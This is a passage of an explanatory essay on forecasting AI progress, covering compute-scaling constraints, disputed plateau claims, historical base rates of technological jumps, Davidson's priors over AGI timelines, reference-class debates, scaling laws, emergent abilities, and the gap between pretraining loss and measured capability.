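Another approach is to list the inputs that continued growth would need and estimate how much of each will be available. In August 2024, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this for the computing power used in the largest training runs, which had been growing about fourfold a year. Their study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, examined electric power, chip manufacturing, training data and the "latency wall", a limit on training speed caused by unavoidable delays in the computation.

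Researchers concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the computing power used to train GPT-4, an increase that takes 6.6 years if computing power grows fourfold each year. Power and chips were the tightest constraints, according to The Decoder. The researchers estimated that a training run in 2030 could draw 1 to 5 gigawatts from a local supply, or 2 to 45 gigawatts if developers spread the run across many sites. Chip production depended on advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory.

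Readers can check each part of an analysis like this separately, and later estimates have changed some parts. In a study with the power research institute EPRI, Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Most of that range is above the 2024 estimate for a local supply, so developers would probably have to spread training across sites or find more power than the first study expected. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* put the total capacity of US AI data centres at about 5 gigawatts.

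Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. This is slower than the fourfold growth in the 2024 study, but that figure was for individual training runs. Their compute can grow faster than total capacity for a while if each new run takes a larger share of it. If both rates held and runs did not get longer, that share would rise by 54% a year. Starting from 5%, it would reach 100% in about seven years.

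The 2024 study covered only technical feasibility, but technologies can stall for other reasons, as nuclear power and supersonic airliners did. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* considers more of the possible causes. It again finds that growth can continue to 2030, and lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a departure from the trend. Estimating how likely investors are to lose confidence is much harder than adding up power capacity. Even a correct forecast of computing power would not show how much more capable the resulting models will be.

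The Red Brick Wall shows how the opposite mistake can happen: a list of constraints can make a plateau seem certain because the solutions do not exist yet. Constraint analysis is better at identifying what could stop a trend than at predicting when it would stop.

### Two claims that AI was levelling off

In November 2024 several news outlets reported that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, was producing smaller gains than before. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that results from scaling it up had plateaued. For two years outsiders could not properly check these claims, because the leading companies did not publish the relevant measurements.

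OpenAI's record of how well its models predict unseen code, published in November 2026, contradicts the broad claim that pretraining has plateaued. The record covers models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, plus an unreleased model. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) concludes from it that pretraining kept improving while public attention moved to later stages of training. The narrower claim, that each increase in computing power improved models less than before, remains open because OpenAI plotted the results by date. Raschka notes that a chart against computing power would still be useful.

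The second claim came from a fitted curve. In February 2026 Ge, Bastani and Bastani, in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, reanalysed METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. METR had found steady exponential growth, and when it tried an S-curve, the inflection point was far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve with an inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

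Part of the disagreement comes from how the two groups measured errors. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counted equally for weak and strong models. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizons themselves. On that measure, fitting 4 minutes to a model with a 2-minute horizon adds 4 to the total, while fitting 110 minutes to a model with a 100-minute horizon adds 100. The first error is larger in proportion but hardly affects the fit. The curve therefore depends mostly on the last few models, where a short run of smaller gains can look like a bend.

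The S-curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues warn against reading much into this comparison. METR's curve was not designed to minimise squared error, and the S-curve was fitted and tested on the same few models. They describe continued exponential growth as plausible and say the data alone cannot rule out either view.

Later results are evidence against the simple curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which for this curve was June 2025. Horizons could therefore double only once from their fitted level at that date, and growth should have been slowing by spring 2026. But METR's best figure at the stricter 80% success rate doubled that spring.

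The paper also contains a model in which a system's horizon depends on the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for the "reasoning" training that companies added from late 2024. The product of several S-curves with staggered inflection points can look exponential until the last one flattens. On this view, continued growth depends on new breakthroughs arriving in time, and Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can show whether to expect one.

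This model is harder to refute because its projection stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026, so results from the first half of that year can't be used to choose between the two. Its account of base models looks doubtful, though. It puts their inflection point at 21 November 2024, but OpenAI's later base models kept getting better at prediction. This evidence is not decisive, because a model can get better at predicting code without a proportional increase in the length of task it can complete.

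## How often has progress jumped ahead of its trend?

Breakthroughs can also push a technology far above its trend line, often without warning in the earlier data. From 2015 to 2019, the research group AI Impacts searched the history of other technologies to see how often such jumps happen and to help judge how likely one is in AI.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how researchers measured jumps ahead of a trend. They chose a metric, such as the pounds of cotton a worker could clean in a day, and collected its record values over time. For each new record, they estimated the earlier rate of progress, usually as a straight line or an exponential. They then calculated how long the new gain would have taken at that rate and subtracted the years that had actually passed.

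Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 is a gain of 200 units, which would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Five years passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If a metric stalls for a century and then makes up exactly the progress expected in that time, the discontinuity is zero, because the century that passed is subtracted.

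AI Impacts counted jumps of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years "large". It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough to show that the new record was a real departure from it.

How far a jump is ahead of its trend depends heavily on the curve used for the trend. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century British steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend based on Royal Navy warships. But the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it is vertical, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that.

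### Two jumps and a false alarm

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 37 trends. Ten events caused large, robust jumps, and five more caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years ahead of the trend. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but the earlier data were too noisy or sparse for that to be remarkable.

Nuclear weapons caused one of the largest jumps. The power of explosives per kilogram, relative to TNT, had risen from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, or one doubling every 500 years. The Nagasaki bomb reached about 4,500, which is 11 doublings above 2, or some 5,600 years of progress at the old rate. With more exact data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years, and at over 3,000 under other reasonable choices of trend. Nuclear reactions release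 so much more energy than chemical ones that even a crude bomb was bound to far exceed the old trend.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could already fly at about 30 miles per hour, a speed liners did not average until 1909, but it could not fly nearly as far as the 1,600 miles needed. Aircraft gradually became faster over the 16 years it took them to gain that range, so the transatlantic speed record jumped when they first made the crossing. A forecaster who tracked the speed and range of aircraft separately could have seen the jump coming. Grace thinks the jump from intercontinental missiles could also have been foreseen, because the speed of rockets was rising faster than that of planes.

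AI Impacts also expected to find a jump from penicillin, and looked for it in the treatment of syphilis. US deaths from the disease fell steeply around the time penicillin arrived, but the fastest drop slightly predates any plausible wide use of the drug. An earlier drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", was apparently about as effective in patients who took it. Penicillin's main advantage was being much less unpleasant to take. Penicillin was an important drug, but it arrived when treatment was already improving very quickly.

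Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. In 15 of the trends the rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a new ceramic brought 140 years of progress at once, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, forecasters have reason to doubt that the old rate will resume after a jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the same combination in AI. On three of four metrics, "reasoning" models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

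### From suspected jumps to a base rate

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives detailed statistics for 38 trends, of which 12, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. The share among all technologies is probably much lower, because the researchers began with about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have jumped and preferred metrics that seemed likely to show a jump. They therefore treat their figures as a "loose upper bound". However, they studied some trends only for limited periods and may have missed jumps outside them, which would make the count too low.

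Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors were presumably not looking for jumps. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of them "big", or 24% of the sample. He then guessed that a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving 4 out of 50, or roughly 10%.

AI Impacts had already studied seven of the technologies that Sempere thought had plausibly made a big jump, and found large, robust jumps in three. That fits his guess of a third, though seven cases are very few. Sempere relied mostly on his own reading of Wikipedia entries, so another judge might get quite different numbers. His list also leaves out technologies too obscure or unsuccessful to appear in a history of technology.

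To turn this share into a chance per year, a forecaster also needs to know how long jumps take to arrive. Sempere counted from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later, and left out printing, which jumped long before 1750. The average wait for the first big jump was 88 years, or about a 1% chance per year. When he counted from the first mention of each technology instead, the average wait rose to 1,055 years and the chance fell tenfold, to about 0.1% per year.

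The table uses the 1% figure and assumes that the yearly chance stays constant.

| Case | Chance per year of a large, robust jump | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Average trend in AI Impacts' collection | 0.1% | 1% |
| Trends in that collection with at least one such jump | 0.2% | 2% |
| Sempere: any technology (10% ever jump, at 1% a year) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Sempere: a technology known to be the jumping kind | 1% | 10% |
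| Sempere: AI (30% chance of being that kind, at 2% a year) | 0.6% | 5% |

The first and third rows are similar partly by chance. AI Impacts selected trends that were likely to jump, but some of its records go back thousands of years, through long periods when little happened. Sempere informally adjusted the figures for AI, partly because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might have been a jump. That is doubtful, since GPT-3 followed a scaling law that OpenAI had already measured.

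All these rates are for a single trend or technology. If 20 independent AI metrics each have a 0.1% chance of jumping per year, the chance that at least one jumps within ten years is 18%. Real AI metrics tend to move together, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above the 1% for a single metric. There is therefore no single base rate for a jump in AI progress until the forecaster names the metric.

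### Which metrics jump?

Some kinds of metric jump much more often than others. AI Impacts distinguished features, which are desirable but not the main point of a product, from measures of how well the product does its job. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, had an average of two large jumps each, counting doubtful ones, while the six trends in product performance had none. Both groups are small, and the researchers had looked for features that seemed likely to jump.

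Nuclear weapons show the same contrast within one technology. Each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, while TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920. The cost data are poor, and the TNT figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but the available figures show no obvious jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests one reason is that people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and so find many small ones.

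Smooth metrics are less reassuring if people only find them afterwards. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that progress may look gradual only in retrospect, once people know which metric to plot. For example, explosive power per dollar would have given a planner in 1944 little idea of the damage a single aircraft could soon do to a city with an atomic bomb.

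The ten-year threshold is also a poor fit for a field that moves as fast as AI. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is a 145,000-fold increase. To meet the threshold, a model that could do one-hour tasks would have to be followed directly by one that could do tasks of about 70 working years. Much smaller jumps would still matter a lot. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the deep-learning boom, was only a few years ahead of its trend, and that trend was two years long.

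The jumps that attracted attention in 2026 were even smaller in calendar time. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview brought more than eight months of progress in two months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. By AI Impacts' measure, that is a discontinuity of about six months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* put the model around seven months ahead of trend in cybersecurity. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that some of this may have been catching up or the result of a one-off increase in training compute.

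For AI, comparing each improvement in the record with the usual size of improvement is more useful. *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) did this with a statistical model of record improvements, first in video-game speedruns and then in machine-learning benchmarks. In the model, at most one improvement in fifty is more than ten times the usual size. For a benchmark with five new records a year, that is at most one such improvement per decade on average.

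There are also reasons to expect large jumps in overall AI capability to be rare. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that when progress requires solving several problems together, solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks. When solutions can replace one another, slow progress elsewhere partly offsets a breakthrough in one area. This depends on the list of problems staying much the same, which the paper accepts a large enough paradigm shift could change. Even then, the effect might be slow to appear. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that some new algorithms help mainly in large training runs, and that developers must adapt them to existing hardware.

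### Using past failures to estimate a date

Reference classes can also help forecast when something will happen, even if it has never happened before. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what probability a forecaster should give to AGI by 2036 if they knew almost nothing except how long people had been trying to build it. He defined AGI strictly, as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

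Davidson started with Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(n + 2) after n failures and no successes. He treated each year since 1956, when AI research began as a field, as one attempt. That made 64 failures by 2020, so the chance for the next year was 1 in 66, and the chance by 2036 was about 20%. But the same rule would have given the field's founders a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten years, which is absurdly high for such an ambitious project.

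He therefore used a more general formula:

chance on the next attempt = 1 ÷ (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance of success on the first attempt, and n is again the number of failures. Davidson calls v the number of "virtual successes", and it controls how fast failures lower the estimate. If the first-year chance is 1 in 100, then 100 years of failure lower it to 1 in 200 when v is 1, but only to 1 in 110 when v is 10. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1.

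Davidson's preferred first-year chance was about 1 in 300, with v set to 1. After 64 failures, the chance for 2021 was 1/(300 + 64), or 1 in 364. If that year failed too, the next year's chance would be 1 in 365, and so on. The chance of failing in all 16 years up to 2036 is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 95.8%

which leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. The 64 failures barely matter here, because they only lower the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Nearly everything depends on the first-year chance, and for that Davidson turned to reference classes.

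| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build: optimistic estimate | 1 in 50 | 12% |
| The same class: conservative estimate | 1 in 300 | 4.2% |
| The same class: lower bound | 1 in 3,000 | 0.5% |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | at most 1 in 100 | at most 8.9% |
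| Developments that transformed work and society | at most 1 in 130 | at most 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1 in 170 | 6.4% |

Davidson considered the first class the most relevant, but the estimates from that class alone differ by a factor of more than 20. It contains 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years, and he had to guess how much to adjust for fields that failed. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but he thought they were the least similar to AGI.

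Counting years also gives a quiet year in the 1970s the same weight as a year of huge investment. In other versions, Davidson counted each 1% increase in total research effort, or in the computing power of the largest training run, as an attempt. A fourfold increase in that computing power in one year would count as about 139 attempts. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he used research effort and 15% when he used computing power. When he combined the versions, with some weight on a later starting date and a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, he got 8%. Other inputs that he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18%.

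The method leaves out how capable AI already is and how fast it is improving. If 2026 ends without AGI, the yearly version lowers the chance from 1 in 364 in 2020 to 1 in 370, however much AI improved in between. Davidson intended the result as a starting point to adjust with other evidence. He also expected it to be too high for the first few years after 2020, because AI was then far from AGI. The method is most useful for checking confident claims. For example, to put the chance of AGI by 2036 far below 5%, someone would have had to expect before research began that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

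### Which class does AI belong to?

The case for reference classes comes partly from experiments on everyday planning. *Inside/outside view* describes one in which students who pictured exactly how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Students asked only for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. The economist Robin Hanson argues that forecasters should look for similar past cases instead of imagining the future in detail. Yudkowsky replies that this leads to "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one of its own. He accepts the method only where the past cases resemble the new one about as closely as they resemble each other, as they easily do with Christmas shopping.

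Forecasters have no agreed rule for choosing a reference class in advance. *Multitudinous outside views* suggests that Hanson would compare AI with supposedly game-changing technologies that have not yet attracted much investment. AI has since attracted too much investment to fit that class. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), recommended using several classes and thinking harder if they give different forecasts. For AI they do, and the best-known dispute is about whether it belongs with electricity and the internet.

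The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. Their best argument is that a technology changes society only when people deploy it, and the main obstacles to deployment lie outside the technology. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century equipment, despite the obvious drawbacks, because institutions are hard to reform. An AI that improves its own design does not remove such obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect gradual effects even if capabilities advance quickly.

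The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, considers this the wrong reference class. Its best argument is that no earlier technology, including electricity, could take over the research that improves it, whereas AI companies already use AI to develop AI. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* adds that the most eager users set the pace of adoption, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions while hospitals were still cautious about official tools. The evidence on adoption is mixed. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years, but the AI use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

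A base rate for jumps cannot settle this dispute, because neither side predicts a jump. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk, the *AI 2027* group also expects continuous progress, but with a rapid acceleration once AI automates AI research. The two sides disagree about whether better AI can overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory. Electricity and computers are reasonable comparisons for the spread of today's AI through hospitals and offices, and there are decades of data on how long their adoption took. But there are no past cases from which to estimate how fast AI research would move after AI took it over.

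## What can scaling laws predict?

AI developers can forecast from small-scale experiments, which isn't possible for something like the 2030 solar market. Before an expensive training run, they can train dozens of small models by the same method, measure how fast the models improve with size, and extend that curve to the large model. A scaling law is the formula for the curve.

The formula predicts pretraining loss. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. To measure the loss, as Raschka explains, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results. A model that gave three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 10% has a loss of (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.30) ÷ 3 = 1.46 on them. A lower loss means better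 predictions. Some researchers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

### Two laws that disagreed

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss fell as a power law in model size, training data and computing power. Each tenfold increase in one of these cut the loss by a fixed percentage, as long as the others were not limiting the model. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Wright's law for costs has the same form.

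The law also implied that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), this advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

This was poor advice. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so a model twice as large should get twice as much text. The usual rule of thumb from their work is 20 tokens per parameter (parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model). GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

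Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their law by training Chinchilla, which used the same amount of computation as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points higher than Gopher.

The first law fitted its data well but was still wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the way the earlier team had lowered the learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* found that this made little difference and that other details mattered more. For example, the warm-up phase at the start of training was too long for the smaller models, and the best settings varied with model size. The small models therefore performed worse than they should have, by an amount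 that changed with size, and this distorted the curve. A forecaster would have trouble noticing this from the finished chart alone.

### Calculating a loss

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second and third terms are the added loss from having a finite model and finite data, respectively. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

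For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.0521 + 0.2511 = 1.993

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives

1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 = 1.937

The scaling law adds more to Chinchilla's predicted loss than to Gopher's for model size, but much less for data. The resulting drop in loss raises the typical probability (the geometric mean) given to the correct token only from 13.6% to 14.4%, yet Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU.

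These constants later turned out to be wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, recovered the data from a published chart and refitted the formula. The new constants were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The original fitting program had apparently stopped too early.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
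| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.993 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Hypothetical model, 100 times Chinchilla's size and data | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.752 | 1.848 |

The correction strengthened the case for the main advice. For the amount of compute used to train Chinchilla, the original constants imply an ideal of more than 90 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 18, which is close to the rule of thumb. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) adds to confidence in the advice by showing that the key results barely change across three possible interpretations of the original study's model sizes, which differ by up to 15.2%.

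The correction changed long-range forecasts more. The losses predicted with the original and corrected constants differ by 0.037 for Chinchilla and by 0.095 for the hypothetical model, which would take 10,000 times as much computing power. The difference is much larger in forecasts of when the loss will reach a given level. A developer who started from Chinchilla's budget and increased model size and data equally would need 2.9 times the computing power to reach a loss of 1.90 according to the original constants, and 36 times according to the corrected ones. If computing power grows fourfold a year, that would take nine months by the first forecast and more than two and a half years by the second.

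### The GPT-4 forecast

The clearest success for scaling laws is a forecast that OpenAI made about its own model. According to the company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), researchers fitted a simpler formula, with total computing power C as the only input:

L = aC^b + c

The exponent b is negative, and c is the loss that remains however much computing power the developer adds. The researchers fitted the curve to models trained by the same method as GPT-4 with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results from the run, they predicted its final loss on internal OpenAI code that was not in the training data. When training finished, the loss was almost exactly on the curve.

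This result is impressive, given that ten-year forecasts of solar prices are typically off by about a factor of two even with a long record, and OpenAI extended its curve across four orders of magnitude. OpenAI could do this because it controlled the input and kept the method fixed, which nobody can do for the solar industry. But the result is a single forecast, published by a company that could choose which successes to report, and the report plots the losses without giving the numbers.

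OpenAI also predicted a more practical measure, the share of programming problems in the HumanEval test that GPT-4 would solve. It sorted the problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, then extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The predictions were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, which small models almost never solve and which would therefore have provided little data to extrapolate from. Unfortunately, people often most want forecasts about tasks that no current model can do.

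### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collects many cases of this problem. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not predict it. On three-digit addition and similar arithmetic, for example, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of computing power, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. If abilities really arrive like this, forecasters cannot predict them from a smooth fall in loss.

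Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) offered a less mysterious explanation, that harsh scoring creates the jump. For example, a problem might take ten steps and earn marks only if all ten are right. If the average loss per step is ℓ and errors are independent, the chance of getting every step right is e^(−10ℓ). In the table, ℓ is assumed to halve with each tenfold increase in computing power.

| Computing power | Loss per step | Chance of getting one step right | Average steps right out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right |
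|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 37% | 3.7 | 0.005% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 61% | 6.1 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 78% | 7.8 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 88% | 8.8 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 0.0625 | 94% | 9.4 | 54% |

The number of correct steps rises steadily and starts to level off, while the chance of a fully correct answer seems to jump suddenly from zero. Small tests exaggerate the jump. On a test of 100 problems, the model in the second row has about an even chance of scoring zero. The model in the first row would need about 22,000 problems to get one right on average.

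Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They also made image models appear to show emergent abilities by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

Forecasters can therefore measure the loss per step in small models and calculate when complete answers will become common. The jump still matters, though. Someone who needs a ten-digit account number has no use for nine correct digits, so the last column of the table may be the right measure. The calculation depends on knowing how many steps a task has and how the errors are related, which is easy for addition and hard for a task like finding a bug in a large program.

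Smooth scoring does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tasks, even with smooth scoring, models do no better than guessing until their pretraining loss falls below a certain level. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites this and newer work to conclude that careful metrics reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. The original claim of emergence was therefore too strong, but it would also be too strong to claim that the right score makes every ability predictable.

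### Do test scores follow the loss?

Many researchers have tried to extend scaling laws from loss to scores on particular tasks, called "downstream" performance. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that scores, after a simple transformation, lay close to a straight line against pretraining loss in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend.

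The other 61% may still be predictable, since a curve can be regular without being a straight line. But it would be reckless to assume that a new task follows a clean law without checking. On some tasks, scores fall as models grow, and on others they fall and then recover. One example of a recovery is hindsight neglect, a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was sensible when a good bet lost or a bad one won. Larger models had been getting worse at this, but GPT-4 suddenly did very well.

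Multiple-choice tests are one case where a model's loss can improve while its score gets worse. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 30%, but raises the probability of a tempting wrong answer from 15% to 35%. Its loss on the correct answer has improved, but it now gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster would also have to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers, and an average loss over billions of tokens contains very little information about those.

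The link between loss and capabilities is much stronger when developers keep the training data the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which models with equal loss and the same pretraining data had corresponding capabilities, even when they differed in size, architecture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). This condition is easy to meet in a laboratory but hard to meet over several years of competition between companies, which keep changing their training data.

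Even a reliable link between loss and ability has to be measured before anyone can use it. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss on OpenAI's own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. These figures are not comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94, because the text and the tokenizers are different. In 2022, OpenAI could have used a scaling law to estimate roughly how much computing power its existing method would need to reach 0.76, but not to predict that its models would start solving open problems there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), remarks that nobody predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss.

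### GPT-4o and o3: the same loss, very different abilities

After pretraining, developers train models further. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. From late 2024, OpenAI used this method on a large scale to make "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first was o1, and o3 followed in April 2025.

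Pretraining loss does not reflect any of this, because researchers measure it before reinforcement learning. In November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that AI companies use the measure to set common limits on development. Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but warns that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

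The table gives the approximate losses and the scores on Anthropic's capability index from that reply, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports them. The last column adds scores from Epoch AI's public Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
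| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

o3 came out 11 months after GPT-4o and has almost the same loss, but it scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index and 18 points higher on Epoch AI's. Before reasoning models, the best score on Epoch AI's index was rising by about 6 points a year, so an 18-point gain would have taken about three years.

GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and scored about 9 or 10 points higher, so better pretraining helped. But a forecaster who ranked models by loss would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above o3, which had a higher loss but scored about 10 points higher.

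Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. That seems right, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. When OpenAI announced o3, it said it had increased both the computing power for reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning during answering by an order of magnitude. GPT-4o answers without such reasoning, so part of o3's advantage comes from doing more work per question, although reinforcement learning taught it to use that work well.

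Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly identical losses, but their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, according to oaoage.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how large such gains are more generally. He took 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted their Epoch scores to the pretrained model's loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models were improving by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress (52%, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%) came from something other than lower loss. The result hardly changed when he measured loss on web text instead of code. This matters because a common objection to OpenAI's figures is that newer models may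 predict code better simply because they train on more of it.

The share can be much higher than half. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-4 scored 126 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5.2 scored 153. Even a perfect forecast of OpenAI's pretraining loss would have missed almost all of that progress. Loss can also improve faster without a matching change in the index. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, but the Epoch index shows no matching break in its trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

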